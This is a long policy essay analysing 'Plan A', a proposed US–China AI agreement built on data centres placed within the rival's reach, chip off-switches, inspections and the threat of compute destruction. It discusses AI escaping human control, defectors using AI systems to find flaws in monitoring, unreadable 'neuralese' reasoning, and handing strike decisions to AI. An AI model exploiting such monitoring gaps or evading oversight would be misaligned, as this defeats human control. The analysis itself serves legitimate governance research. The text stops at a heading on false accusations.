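Suppose the two governments fall out over Taiwan and the agreement collapses. China moves to seize the American sites in Mongolia, and the United States moves to seize the Chinese sites in Canada. The staff at each site can't hold off an army, but they can destroy the chips before it arrives rather than hand them over. Each country then relies on its *cold storage*, a stock of compute that the agreement let it keep out of its rival's reach.

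Cold storage would roughly match what each country had before the deal, but it could grow in fairly harmless ways. One of Plan A's authors suggests adding large numbers of chips with a safe model's weights built permanently into the hardware. These could keep some AI services running after a collapse but couldn't run any other model.

Kokotajlo argues that the sites should be close to the rival. If the American data centres were far from China, the two armies might fight a war over them. The United States might win and keep its compute, or China might decide that destroying it wasn't worth the fighting. If they were in Mongolia, the United States would know that it couldn't win, so it would wreck its own chips and leave. Chinese missiles landing in Northern Virginia, outside Washington, could easily start a world war, according to Kokotajlo. A collapse of the arrangement with foreign sites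 could start one too, but Kokotajlo thinks the risk would be lower.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed sites may instead invite an attack. A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can wait during a crisis. Data centres on a rival's border wouldn't survive one, so a false alarm might push one side into seizing or destroying them too early. This objection gets stronger as compute grows. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a day, as Forethought's figures suggest for 2040, the side whose chips survive a day longer might win.

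### What each side would have left

Forethought reports how Plan A divides the world's compute in 2040 and how it divides cold storage. It also calculates that total compute would grow about 10,000-fold over the 2030s. In the table below, the world's compute at the start of the deal is 100 units, and cold storage is assumed to hold the same amount.

| | Share before destruction | Units before | Units in cold storage | Share after destruction |
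|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 350,000 | 80 | 80% |
| China | 20% | 200,000 | 8 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 45% | 450,000 | 12 | 12% |

Destruction would therefore increase the American lead in compute from 1.75 times China's total to 10 times. The second figure depends on how much compute China has when it signs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share will rise from about 11 per cent today to 15 per cent by 2031, when the United States will have a little under 70 per cent. If the compute in cold storage were split in those 2031 proportions, the United States would have about 4.6 times as much as China after destruction, still far more than the 1.75 times it had before.

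This makes the threat of destruction a better restraint on China than on the United States. If China cheats, the United States can destroy the new compute and recover a large lead, but if the United States cheats, China can respond only by putting itself much further behind. Forethought concludes that destruction would probably harm China's chances in the race that followed. China would still gain time for diplomacy or sabotage, because a race on 80 units would be far slower than one on 350,000.

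Algorithms and chip technology also matter in such a race. Forethought expects China to have caught up with American algorithms by then, and most likely with American chip technology, and China would keep both. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's compute, even if nobody had cheated. Nobody can know today which economy will depend more on AI in 2040, so both governments would have to worry about this when they signed.

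Negotiators could instead divide cold storage 35 to 20, so that destruction would leave the balance unchanged. But the United States would give up most of its lead by signing, even if the deal collapsed a year later. A compromise would start at 80 to 8 and adjust the shares every year. That would let China build up a reserve that American forces couldn't easily reach.

Other countries' share of the world's compute would fall the most, from 45 per cent to 12, possibly because of a dispute they had no part in.

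The table also shows how thorough the destruction would have to be. If one chip in 10,000 survived in 2040, together they would provide as much compute as all the cold storage in the world. If Chinese troops captured one American chip in 10,000 intact, China would have 43 units instead of 8, and the American lead would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold. China would therefore have a strong reason to seize the sites quickly rather than frighten the staff into destroying them.

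Combining foreign sites with chip switches could make this worse, because China could sign continue messages for any American chips it captured. To prevent this, the chips would have to require an American signature as well.

### What would the hosts want?

Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as sovereign states. Each would accept a huge foreign-owned industry that its neighbour's army might later seize.

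Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, the negotiators can pick another country. A replacement would be easier to find for American sites than for Chinese ones, because China has 14 land neighbours and the United States has only Canada and Mexico.

Hosts could also demand a lot in return. Astral Codex Ten lists Plan A's offers to countries outside the core agreement: data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo adds that a host might own some of the data centres and have the right to see inside them. Mongolia has no AI industry, so it might otherwise have no say in how AI develops. A host could also destroy the sites, a power that Kokotajlo considers a huge concession by the owners. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that these benefits are a nice gesture rather than strictly necessary, since other countries can't do much with AI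 by themselves. That may be true of most countries, but Plan A can't put its data centres abroad without willing hosts, which gives those hosts bargaining power.

A country that China's army can easily enter is also one that Beijing can easily pressure. Mongolia, for example, borders only China and Russia, so American equipment and repair crews would have to travel through or over one of them. China could slow American AI with customs inspections without breaking the agreement.

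Moving abroad would also delay companies. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. At that rate, a site as large as the one in Memphis would lose about $4.7 billion. Canada is a competitive place to build, and would rank above the United States if American projects took a year longer. The delay from moving abroad would matter less if every company faced it, because none would fall behind the others.

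The amount of construction is a bigger problem. Plan A's scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, and a hundredfold increase would bring the total to 20 billion worldwide. If the United States owned a third of them and chips became ten times as efficient as those in Memphis, its sites would need about 570 gigawatts, as much as 600 sites the size of the one in Memphis. Mongolia could hardly host all of that by 2033, so the United States would probably need several host countries, each with its own demands.

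### If the owner stays to fight

The plan assumes that an owner who can't hold its sites will destroy them and leave. Forethought worries about a defector that prepares to hold them for just a few days. It might secretly disable the chip switches, disrupt the rival's military operations and fly in troops. By 2033, an intelligence explosion could be so fast that even this short defence would be enough. The defector could also keep copying its model weights and research out of the data centres until the last moment. An American defector could then run the copied model on 80 per cent of the compute in cold storage, while a Chinese defector would have only 8 per cent.

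Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around its data centres and from anywhere near the host country. China could accept this in Canada without moving many forces. For Mongolia, a broad version of the rule might affect American bases in South Korea and Japan, which Washington would be very reluctant to give up.

Geography helps Plan A by making it harder for a defector to fly in defences. American transport planes would have to cross Chinese or Russian airspace to reach Mongolia, and Chinese planes would have to cross the Pacific to reach Canada. A defector would probably do better with defences already on the site, so inspectors would have to look for weapons as well as forbidden training runs. By the mid-2030s, they might also have to check that the robots maintaining the buildings couldn't defend them.

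### More than two powers

Choosing sites gets much harder once a third power can build frontier AI. In Forethought's example, Europe could put some data centres within China's reach and others within America's, but then neither rival could destroy them all. If Europe started an intelligence explosion, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the sites within its reach. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States would have no quick way to stop them.

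Plan A makes this problem more likely because it deliberately helps other countries catch up. By 2040, countries other than the United States and China would together own more compute than either of them. If five powers each wanted to be able to destroy the other four's compute, the agreement would have to provide for 20 threats instead of two.

Chip switches are better suited than location to giving several governments the power to shut down AI development, because a chip can require permission from all of them, while a data centre can be close to only a few. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who should be able to destroy which data centres. The major powers would probably insist on having that ability, but few people would want North Korea to have it. Kokotajlo isn't very worried about these negotiations but finds it quite plausible that they would fail.

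### Factories and robots

Destroying data centres would achieve little if the chip factories survived. Forethought's figures imply that the world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. On the table's scale, it would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 units in the last of those years, or by about 22 units a day. Factories that kept working at that rate could produce as much compute as the whole world holds in cold storage in less than five days.

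Plan A therefore exposes the factories too, along with the robots that could rebuild them. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI-driven industry would operate only in special economic zones that all parties monitor. The zones also have other purposes, such as preventing one country from outgrowing the rest. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times larger after a decade. According to Forethought, each rival could easily destroy the other's zones, which by then would contain most of the physical economy.

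Plan A needs these exposed sites only because it lets compute keep growing. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first, and improving AI slowly through better algorithms instead. If the deal failed, both sides would need time to build more compute before they could race at full speed.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A's approach, because governments can destroy chips but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. Extra compute would also let developers use safer, less efficient methods. If a safer kind of model needed ten times the compute, they could have it after a year or two of construction.

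Forethought answers that governments could start with the ban and lift it later, but would be very reluctant to scrap valuable data centres and factories once they had built them. This is a good reason to build slowly at first. Before moving much of their economies within a rival's reach, governments could run a demonstration at one foreign site to see whether its staff could destroy nearly every chip before an army arrived.

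## Would a state use the switch, and in time?

Even if that demonstration succeeded, a government facing a real violation would have to order the destruction of its rival's compute, knowing that it would probably lose its own. Under Plan A, the time it had to decide would also shrink with every year that the world kept building data centres.

### How quickly could an intelligence explosion happen?

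Forethought's figures for 2033 and 2040 follow from two estimates. In Plan A's scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to do experiments.

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. One that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about 15 days. After four tenfold steps, it would run 625 times faster and take 14 hours.

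The factor of five is uncertain. Larsen (2026), a co-author of Plan A, estimates it as six in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how quickly software is improving today.

| Speed-up from ten times more compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
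| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

Larsen's interval covers a single tenfold change, so applying it four times in a row is a long extrapolation. I trust the 2033 column more than the 2040 one.

The calculation also assumes that chips are the only constraint. Some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a developer has, and researchers need the results before they can choose the next experiment. Nobody knows how much of the original year was spent on this waiting. If it was 5 per cent, or 18 days, an explosion in 2040 would take about 19 days instead of 14 hours. If it was 1 per cent, the explosion would take about four days.

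A defector would have only its own share of the world's compute. In Plan A's scenario, America's share falls from 80 to 35 per cent, so its own compute grows about 4,400-fold, and an American intelligence explosion in 2040 would take roughly a day.

Other considerations point the opposite way. Under Plan A, the governments jointly ban the published algorithms they consider too dangerous to use, and a defector could adopt all of them at once. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try.

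A government that hesitated to use the switch could fall far behind. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI systems had automated AI research, better software could deliver as much AI progress as 6 to 16 years at the recent pace before reaching its limits.

How much harm the extra speed does depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an explosion in 2030 was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But Forethought points out that the chips built under Plan A could create a new danger if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent.

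### What would count as the alarm?

MAIM's main trigger for sabotage is fully autonomous AI research. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that rivals could recognise it reliably. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for much less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted it had surprised them.

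Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information that made its projects look weaker than they were.

Uncertainty of this kind could lead to a war neither side wanted. If each government expects the other to attack as soon as a project gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. The Lowy Institute describes another form of pre-emption, in which a government launches an unfinished and unsafe system because it fears its rival will deploy one sooner.

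Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also dispute the claim by MIRI's David Abecassis that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Most projections range from months to years, which they think leaves plenty of time to respond. If that proved too short, states could agree on earlier thresholds. This answer is reasonable for the next few years but would be unreliable for the 2030s under Plan A, because the same autonomous research would run on far more compute.

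Plan A would give governments much better information than spying does. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that research data centres would publish their logs in real time, so rival companies and governments could notice a dangerous experiment almost immediately. If auditors came only once a month, a developer could wait for them to leave and then work unobserved for a month. However, Forethought worries that a defector could use millions of expert-level AI systems to find flaws in the monitoring. It proposes that AI models everywhere should refuse such requests, but admits that people strengthening the monitoring need to study the same flaws.

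Even complete logs wouldn't show for certain how dangerous an experiment was. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's author contrasts this with nuclear warning systems. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles and bombers, and each side knows the other can detect them. Deterrence would work much less well if each side could rely only on a panel of experts who often disagree to conclude that missiles might be in the air.

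AI experts already disagree about much simpler questions, such as how fast AI is improving. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and that length has grown exponentially for years. Kokotajlo thinks the growth is now faster than exponential, but this is hard to check because the best systems have become too good for METR's test. Two hostile governments would have to interpret evidence like this within days, and each would suspect the other of arguing in bad faith.

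Plan A's scenario includes a dispute of this kind. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. Regulators approve models by testing them before release, and those tests could be worthless for a model that keeps changing afterwards. Chinese regulators consider the research acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten each other and bargain until both countries agree to a ban. Kokotajlo says the authors worry most that regulators will approve something very dangerous.

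A broken rule would be a clearer alarm than a forecast of danger. Inspectors can agree that they were denied access to a site, or that it failed a check, even if they disagree about continual learning. But equipment fails and people make mistakes, so sites where no one is cheating would set off alarms too.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites, and each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm on any day. That gives 100 × 365 × 0.001, or about 36 false alarms a year and 365 in ten years. If one real violation occurs in those ten years and the system detects it, only one alarm in 366 is real. A government that received an alarm and knew nothing else should put the chance of a violation at about 0.3 per cent.

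Further checks would help a great deal. If an independent second check caught every real violation and wrongly confirmed only 1 per cent of false alarms, about 3.7 false alarms would pass both checks over the decade, along with the real one. An alarm that passed both would therefore have a 22 per cent chance of being real. A third check of the same quality would raise that chance to 96 per cent.

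If each check took a day, a government could finish all three within a 15-day explosion in 2033, but a 14-hour explosion in 2040 would be over before it finished the first. The checks would also have to be independent, because a faulty software update that reached every monitoring device could make all three wrong at once. A government planning to cheat might also cause false alarms for months beforehand so that its rival grew used to ignoring them.

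### The victim's choice

Imagine that the checks leave no doubt, and China knows that the United States has started an intelligence explosion. China can destroy the American compute and lose its own in return. Or it can hold back, keep its data centres and join the race. Destruction makes sense for China only if:

(fall in the chance of disaster) × (size of the loss) > (cost of losing its own compute)

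Disaster here could mean that AI escapes human control or that the United States comes to dominate China. The table sets the loss from a disaster at 100 and the loss of China's compute at 15. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Reckless explosion | Explosion with a plausible safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if China holds back | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if China destroys compute | 15% | 5% |
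| Expected benefit of destruction | 25 | 5 |
| Cost to China | 15 | 15 |
| Should China destroy compute? | Yes | No |

Some chance of disaster remains in either case, because the American developer may already have copied its models and research out of the data centres, and both countries would still have some compute.

Doubt about the violation makes destruction less attractive, because China would lose the full 15 even if the alarm were false but would benefit only if it were real. After two checks, with a 22 per cent chance of a real violation, the expected benefit in the first column falls from 25 to about 5. That is less than the loss of 15, so China should wait. After three checks, the expected benefit is about 24, so China should act.

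Waiting has a downside too, because destruction achieves less as the explosion proceeds. If the benefit fell steadily from 25 to zero over the 15 days of an explosion in 2033, it would drop below 15 after about six days. In 2040, China would have less than six hours before the benefit fell that far.

The cost of acting would probably also rise, because the factories and robots that Plan A exposes alongside the data centres would come to make up most of the physical economy. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the wealth AI produces pays for a dividend that supports everyone else. A president who ordered compute destroyed would cut off most voters' income. If the cost rose from 15 to 40 while the danger stayed the same, even the reckless explosion in the first column would no longer justify acting.

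However, a country can rebuild data centres, but it may never recover from the kind of disaster Plan A is meant to prevent. A leader who cared mainly about the distant future might therefore put the loss from disaster at 1,000 rather than 100, and would act in both cases. A leader who doubted that AI could escape control might put it at 20 and never act. The deterrent therefore depends a lot on who is in office, and Plan A would have to last through several changes of government.

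### Why the nuclear comparison misleads

Forethought considers this choice the most worrying weakness of compute destruction. The United States doesn't launch nuclear weapons at Russia because Russia would strike back, and fear of retaliation keeps both countries safe. Under Plan A, however, destroying compute is the punishment for breaking the agreement. If China doesn't punish the United States for cheating because it fears losing its own data centres, that fear protects the government that cheated.

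A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack may also have little left to lose by retaliating, whereas China would still have nearly everything to lose when it decided whether to destroy American compute. Destroying that compute would not improve China's chances in the race that followed either, because the division of cold storage favours the United States.

Businesses would also fight the decision. Forethought points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips and expects vastly more pressure on a government about to destroy most of the economy.

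Kokotajlo answers that the harm is deliberate. Governments would accept it only to stop something even worse, and would handle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

This answer works for an obvious emergency, but Kokotajlo accepts that it may fail when the danger is uncertain. Suppose that after several years a new American president strongly favours AI, and researchers have made real progress on making it safe. American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't fully convinced, but they think the danger probably won't materialise, and may be "too chicken" to wreck their economies over it. The United States expects them to back down and goes ahead.

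Kokotajlo still considers this much better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the technology and criticise the companies' safety claims. The comparison is fair if those years were well spent. But the explosion would also happen much faster than without a deal, leaving almost no time to notice if the safety claims were wrong.

The threat of compute destruction can deter a defector even if the rival might not carry it out. Suppose the defector would gain 50 from an unpunished violation and lose 100 from a punished one. It should then expect to lose by breaking the agreement if the chance of punishment is above one in three. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about MAIM, noting that no rival seems to want to find out exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response.

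But a doubtful threat is least likely to deter the governments most tempted to cheat. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might value success at 300, and the chance of punishment would then have to exceed 75 per cent to deter it.

### Smaller responses

Both proposals include steps governments could take before resorting to destruction. In MAIM these are minor acts of sabotage, and for Plan A Kokotajlo suggests tariffs, extra trade controls or even exclusion from the Olympics.

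*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling such disputes. The World Trade Organization, for example, is supposed to issue rulings that don't simply reflect which country is stronger. Under Plan A, presidents would instead bargain and threaten each other, and the essay asks whether this would mean regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. A formal vote would be hard to design because neither government would want to give a third country the deciding vote. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A's authors had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better proposal, and thought that even muddling through case by case would improve on the status quo.

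Smaller responses make the threat more believable because governments could bear the consequences of carrying them out. Their main drawback is that they take time. Five two-day steps would last ten days, but in the 2033 example destruction stops being worthwhile after six days. A defector would also learn from them that its rival has noticed, which gives it a reason to hurry. So gradual pressure is best suited to the early years of an agreement and to disputes like the one over continual learning, where nobody has yet begun an intelligence explosion.

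### Taking the decision away from people

Forethought suggests that as compute grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a person to approve the attack. A rival could then no longer hope that the other state would hesitate, and the response would take hours or minutes instead of days.

But the AI systems would need very good evidence. With the false-alarm rate above, a system that acted on every alarm would destroy the world's new compute after about ten days. To keep the risk of an accident below 1 per cent over a decade, 100 sites could produce no more than about one false alarm in 36.5 million site-days, a rate about 36,500 times lower than in the example. Observing that many site-days at 100 sites would take 1,000 years, so governments would have to trust the system's design without having properly tested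 it.

An automatic system would also enforce only rules that software can check. It might respond when a site blocked inspectors, but it would do nothing if regulators mistakenly approved a dangerous project, which is Kokotajlo's biggest worry. And to protect themselves from losing control of AI, both governments would have given AI systems the power to wreck their economies.

A milder rule could use the continue messages described earlier. An unexplained alarm would automatically suspend one site's permission to run until inspectors had cleared the site. If each investigation took a day and there were 36 false alarms a year, the 100 sites would lose only about 0.1 per cent of their working time. Officials would then have to justify restarting a suspicious site, which is much easier to ask of them than deciding to destroy an economy. The rule would fail against a defector that had disabled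 its switches or could finish before its permissions expired.

### Building less compute

Governments could also keep an explosion slow by limiting the world's compute. Larsen's list of alternatives that deserve a detailed scenario includes an agreement to cap how many AI chips countries hold or add. Forethought calculates that if the world's compute grew only tenfold by 2040, a one-year explosion would still take about 73 days, which would leave time for several rounds of checks and some diplomacy. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter who had worked on the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could, in many cases, give the world another 15 to 30 years on their own.

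A weaker limit would restrict how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures for their use of compute and, from January 2027, spend no more than 15 per cent of it on making models more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. The proposal is much cheaper than scrapping chips, but the companies would keep the hardware. In the paper's example, a company spent 64 per cent of its compute on such research before the limit. If it returned to that share, its research would run about three times faster, by Larsen's estimate.

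A cap on the total stock leaves open how AI should improve in the meantime. Forethought prefers to let software improve slowly before anyone builds more hardware, the reverse of Plan A's order.

The case for adding hardware first is that larger versions of familiar models may be safer than cleverer new ones. Many current models reason in readable written steps, called a chain of thought. More efficient models might reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. A developer with plenty of chips could do without that efficiency and keep using the readable kind. Kokotajlo suspects that much of the danger comes from changes in how AI works, which can break existing safety methods. He also suspects that running more and bigger models of the current type would be only slightly riskier.

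Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage, but replies that researchers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese models safe. They could do this with help from less capable models that people already understand, while the world has too little compute for a rapid intelligence explosion.

Software-first scaling would also give covert projects more algorithms to steal. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software and chips together so that the best software runs badly on a covert project's hardware. These measures would reduce the problem, but an ordinary leak of research could undo some of them.

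Plan A leaves the question open, and Larsen notes that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. Plan A's preference for hardware relies on governments being willing to destroy it. Kokotajlo accepts that if they aren't, the destroy button doesn't help much and the extra compute makes the intelligence explosion faster.

This strengthens the case for limiting hardware first. Nobody has shown that monitors can detect a violation within hours, that false alarms would be rare enough, or that a government would sacrifice its own compute. If the world had less compute, governments could investigate the first two questions during a period when an intelligence explosion would still take months. The third is harder to investigate because a leader can promise in peacetime to destroy the economy and still refuse when the alarm comes.

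## How could inspections and off-switches be abused?

A government could also use these powers when its rival has done nothing wrong. It might send spies into the rival's data centres posing as inspectors, or threaten to switch off the rival's chips during a trade dispute. An off-switch has to be fast and reliable to be useful in an emergency, which also makes it good for blackmail.

| Abuse | Who gains | What makes it possible | Main safeguard |
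|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A state that can bear a shutdown better than its rival | It can refuse permission for any reason | Shared keys, and some computing that nobody can switch off |
| Espionage | The inspectors' government | Access to the rival's most secret buildings | Sealed equipment that releases very little |
| False accusation | A state that wants an excuse to attack | Frequent false alarms, and evidence that outsiders can't check | A short list of violations, confirmed by a third party |
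| Seizure | Hackers, insiders, a third state or an AI system | A few keys that control millions of chips | Splitting control, and a delay before orders take effect |
| Domestic surveillance | A government that wants to watch its own citizens | Records kept for inspectors | Quick deletion |

### Coercion

Suppose American chips need regular permission from China to keep running, and the two governments quarrel over arms sales to Taiwan. A threat to stop all the chips would be hard to believe, because China would expect to lose its own new compute in return. But China could let permissions lapse at a few sites each week and blame a technical fault. Washington would be very unlikely to wreck both economies in response, so the threat of mutual destruction does little to prevent small acts of coercion.

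Aarne and Petrie treat some of this leverage as a benefit. They describe a version in which each bloc can disable much of the others' compute. They expect countries that are behind to use this power mainly in negotiations, to make the leading countries slow down or share technology. The leading countries might call these demands extortion.

One way to rule out small threats is to issue a single permission for all of a country's chips, so China would have to stop all of them or none. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar restriction for location locks, which could control where chips run without singling out particular chips. But a single permission would also prevent China from using the mildest response to a real alarm, which is to suspend one suspicious site while inspectors investigate.

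Permanent exceptions for approved models would protect hospitals and banks from a threatened shutdown and make a justified shutdown less damaging. If approved models provided 60 per cent of the value of China's new compute, China's loss in the earlier example would fall from 15 to 6. China would then need to be only 24 per cent sure of a violation, instead of 60 per cent, to act against a reckless American project. But the American government would also lose less in a shutdown, so it would have less reason to avoid cheating. The exceptions also work only with chip switches, since soldiers who seize a building stop everything in it.

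A state that depends less on AI than its rival might also be tempted to shut down AI in both countries. If the American and Chinese economies were the same size, but AI provided 40 per cent of American income and only 20 per cent of Chinese income, losing all of it would make China a fifth poorer but leave its economy a third larger than America's. A government that cared about living standards would never choose this, but one preparing for war might. If approved models preserved 60 per cent of AI's contribution in both countries, China's economy would end up only about 10 per cent larger.

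*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Beijing might worry that an unstable American president could trigger the destruction on a whim, since it would be quick and bloodless. Requiring a second government's consent would reduce that danger for chip switches, but less so for data centres abroad, where the rival's army could act alone.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

Suspicion of foreign off-switches has already disrupted the chip trade. In July 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors. The regulators published no evidence of a backdoor, but cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them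 down remotely.

Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor, and summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that let the government decrypt communications and had security flaws. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. But by January 2026 Beijing had cleared three of China's largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

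Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but its objection also applies to Plan A. Hackers could still target the switch even if both governments designed and inspected it, so that it was no longer secret. Beijing's suspicion was also reasonable, even without evidence, because Petrie's firmware proposal relies on security features that Nvidia's H100 already seems to have, and Nvidia controls the key that signs the firmware.

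The tracking proposal that worried Beijing is now close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had been diverted. Supporters insist that this doesn't involve an off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the Act as *requiring* one. Nvidia could still install a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could demand one in another law, so the clause offers a Chinese buyer little protection.

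Industry has also disputed whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had no written confirmation of this from the representatives.

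Nvidia has since begun to tighten its own checks. It will require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, to use a tool that verifies its chips' identity and location if they are outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits.

On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to vote on it, but Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt new export controls within days, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

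The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March had some obvious weaknesses. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose from about four kinds of check. One is "periodic" inspection, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman has no legal training, but inspections of this kind need to include surprise visits.

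Tracking without an off-switch is harder to use for coercion, but it achieves less. Washington might learn that a chip had been diverted to a covert project and be unable to stop it. The tracking is also one-sided, because it would show the United States where exported chips were but give China no information about American data centres.

### Espionage

The UN weapons inspections in Iraq show how spying can ruin an inspection system. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission borrowed most of its staff from governments. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995, which gave them good reason to look for hidden evidence. With help from foreign intelligence services, they began intercepting the communications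 of Iraqi units they suspected of moving weapons.

In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had eavesdropped on Iraq's military for about three years by hiding listening equipment in UNSCOM's network of remote cameras, without telling the commission. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse to obstruct them, and the accusation turned out to be partly true.

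UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed the country for four days. The targets included security units that the inspectors had investigated, and critics argued that the target list drew on their work. The inspectors did not return until November 2002. Spying was only one reason the inspections broke down, but it damaged the commission's reputation and made the inspectors' return harder to negotiate.

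UNSCOM's successor hired its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. An AI inspectorate could adopt both rules. But if it shared little of what it learned, governments would have to trust its word in an emergency, and any that wanted to see the evidence first would respond more slowly.

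Besides model weights and training methods, an AI inspector could collect information that would help their government choose targets for an attack. Satellites already reveal where large data centres are, but inspectors would learn what was inside each building and which parts would be hardest to replace.

Inspections could show a rival where to attack. This matters more for cold storage, which is meant to survive if the agreement fails, than for the data centres that Plan A deliberately places within the rival's reach. Inspectors have to know how many chips are in cold storage, but visiting it also tells them where it is. Each country could instead have its chips counted at a neutral site and then take them away in secret, but the rival could not then check whether the owner was using them for a covert project.

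Replacing human inspectors with software would limit the information an inspection retains. Lawfare notes that both sides can examine the code in advance to confirm it keeps only what a check requires. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated such a system with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Those organisations were working together, but rival governments would also distrust the chips that ran the code.

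Examining a design doesn't always reveal a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers that many people suspect the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. They suggest making both sides justify every design choice, so that a choice with a hidden purpose would stand out. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc build the other's rule-enforcing processors, because a deliberate flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Joint design would take time, and engineers might need both governments' approval to fix an urgent fault.

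One-way data links would protect against hacking through the monitoring equipment. They have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so a device can report from a data centre but nobody can send commands back over the link. Cankaya reports that participants at the Berkeley workshop stressed the need to avoid giving attackers new ways in.

A one-way link doesn't limit what leaves the building, so the sealed room still has to restrict its outputs. The link also can't support an off-switch that uses continue messages, since the chip has to send a request and receive a reply. Engineers can therefore isolate monitoring equipment more completely than off-switches.

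### False accusations

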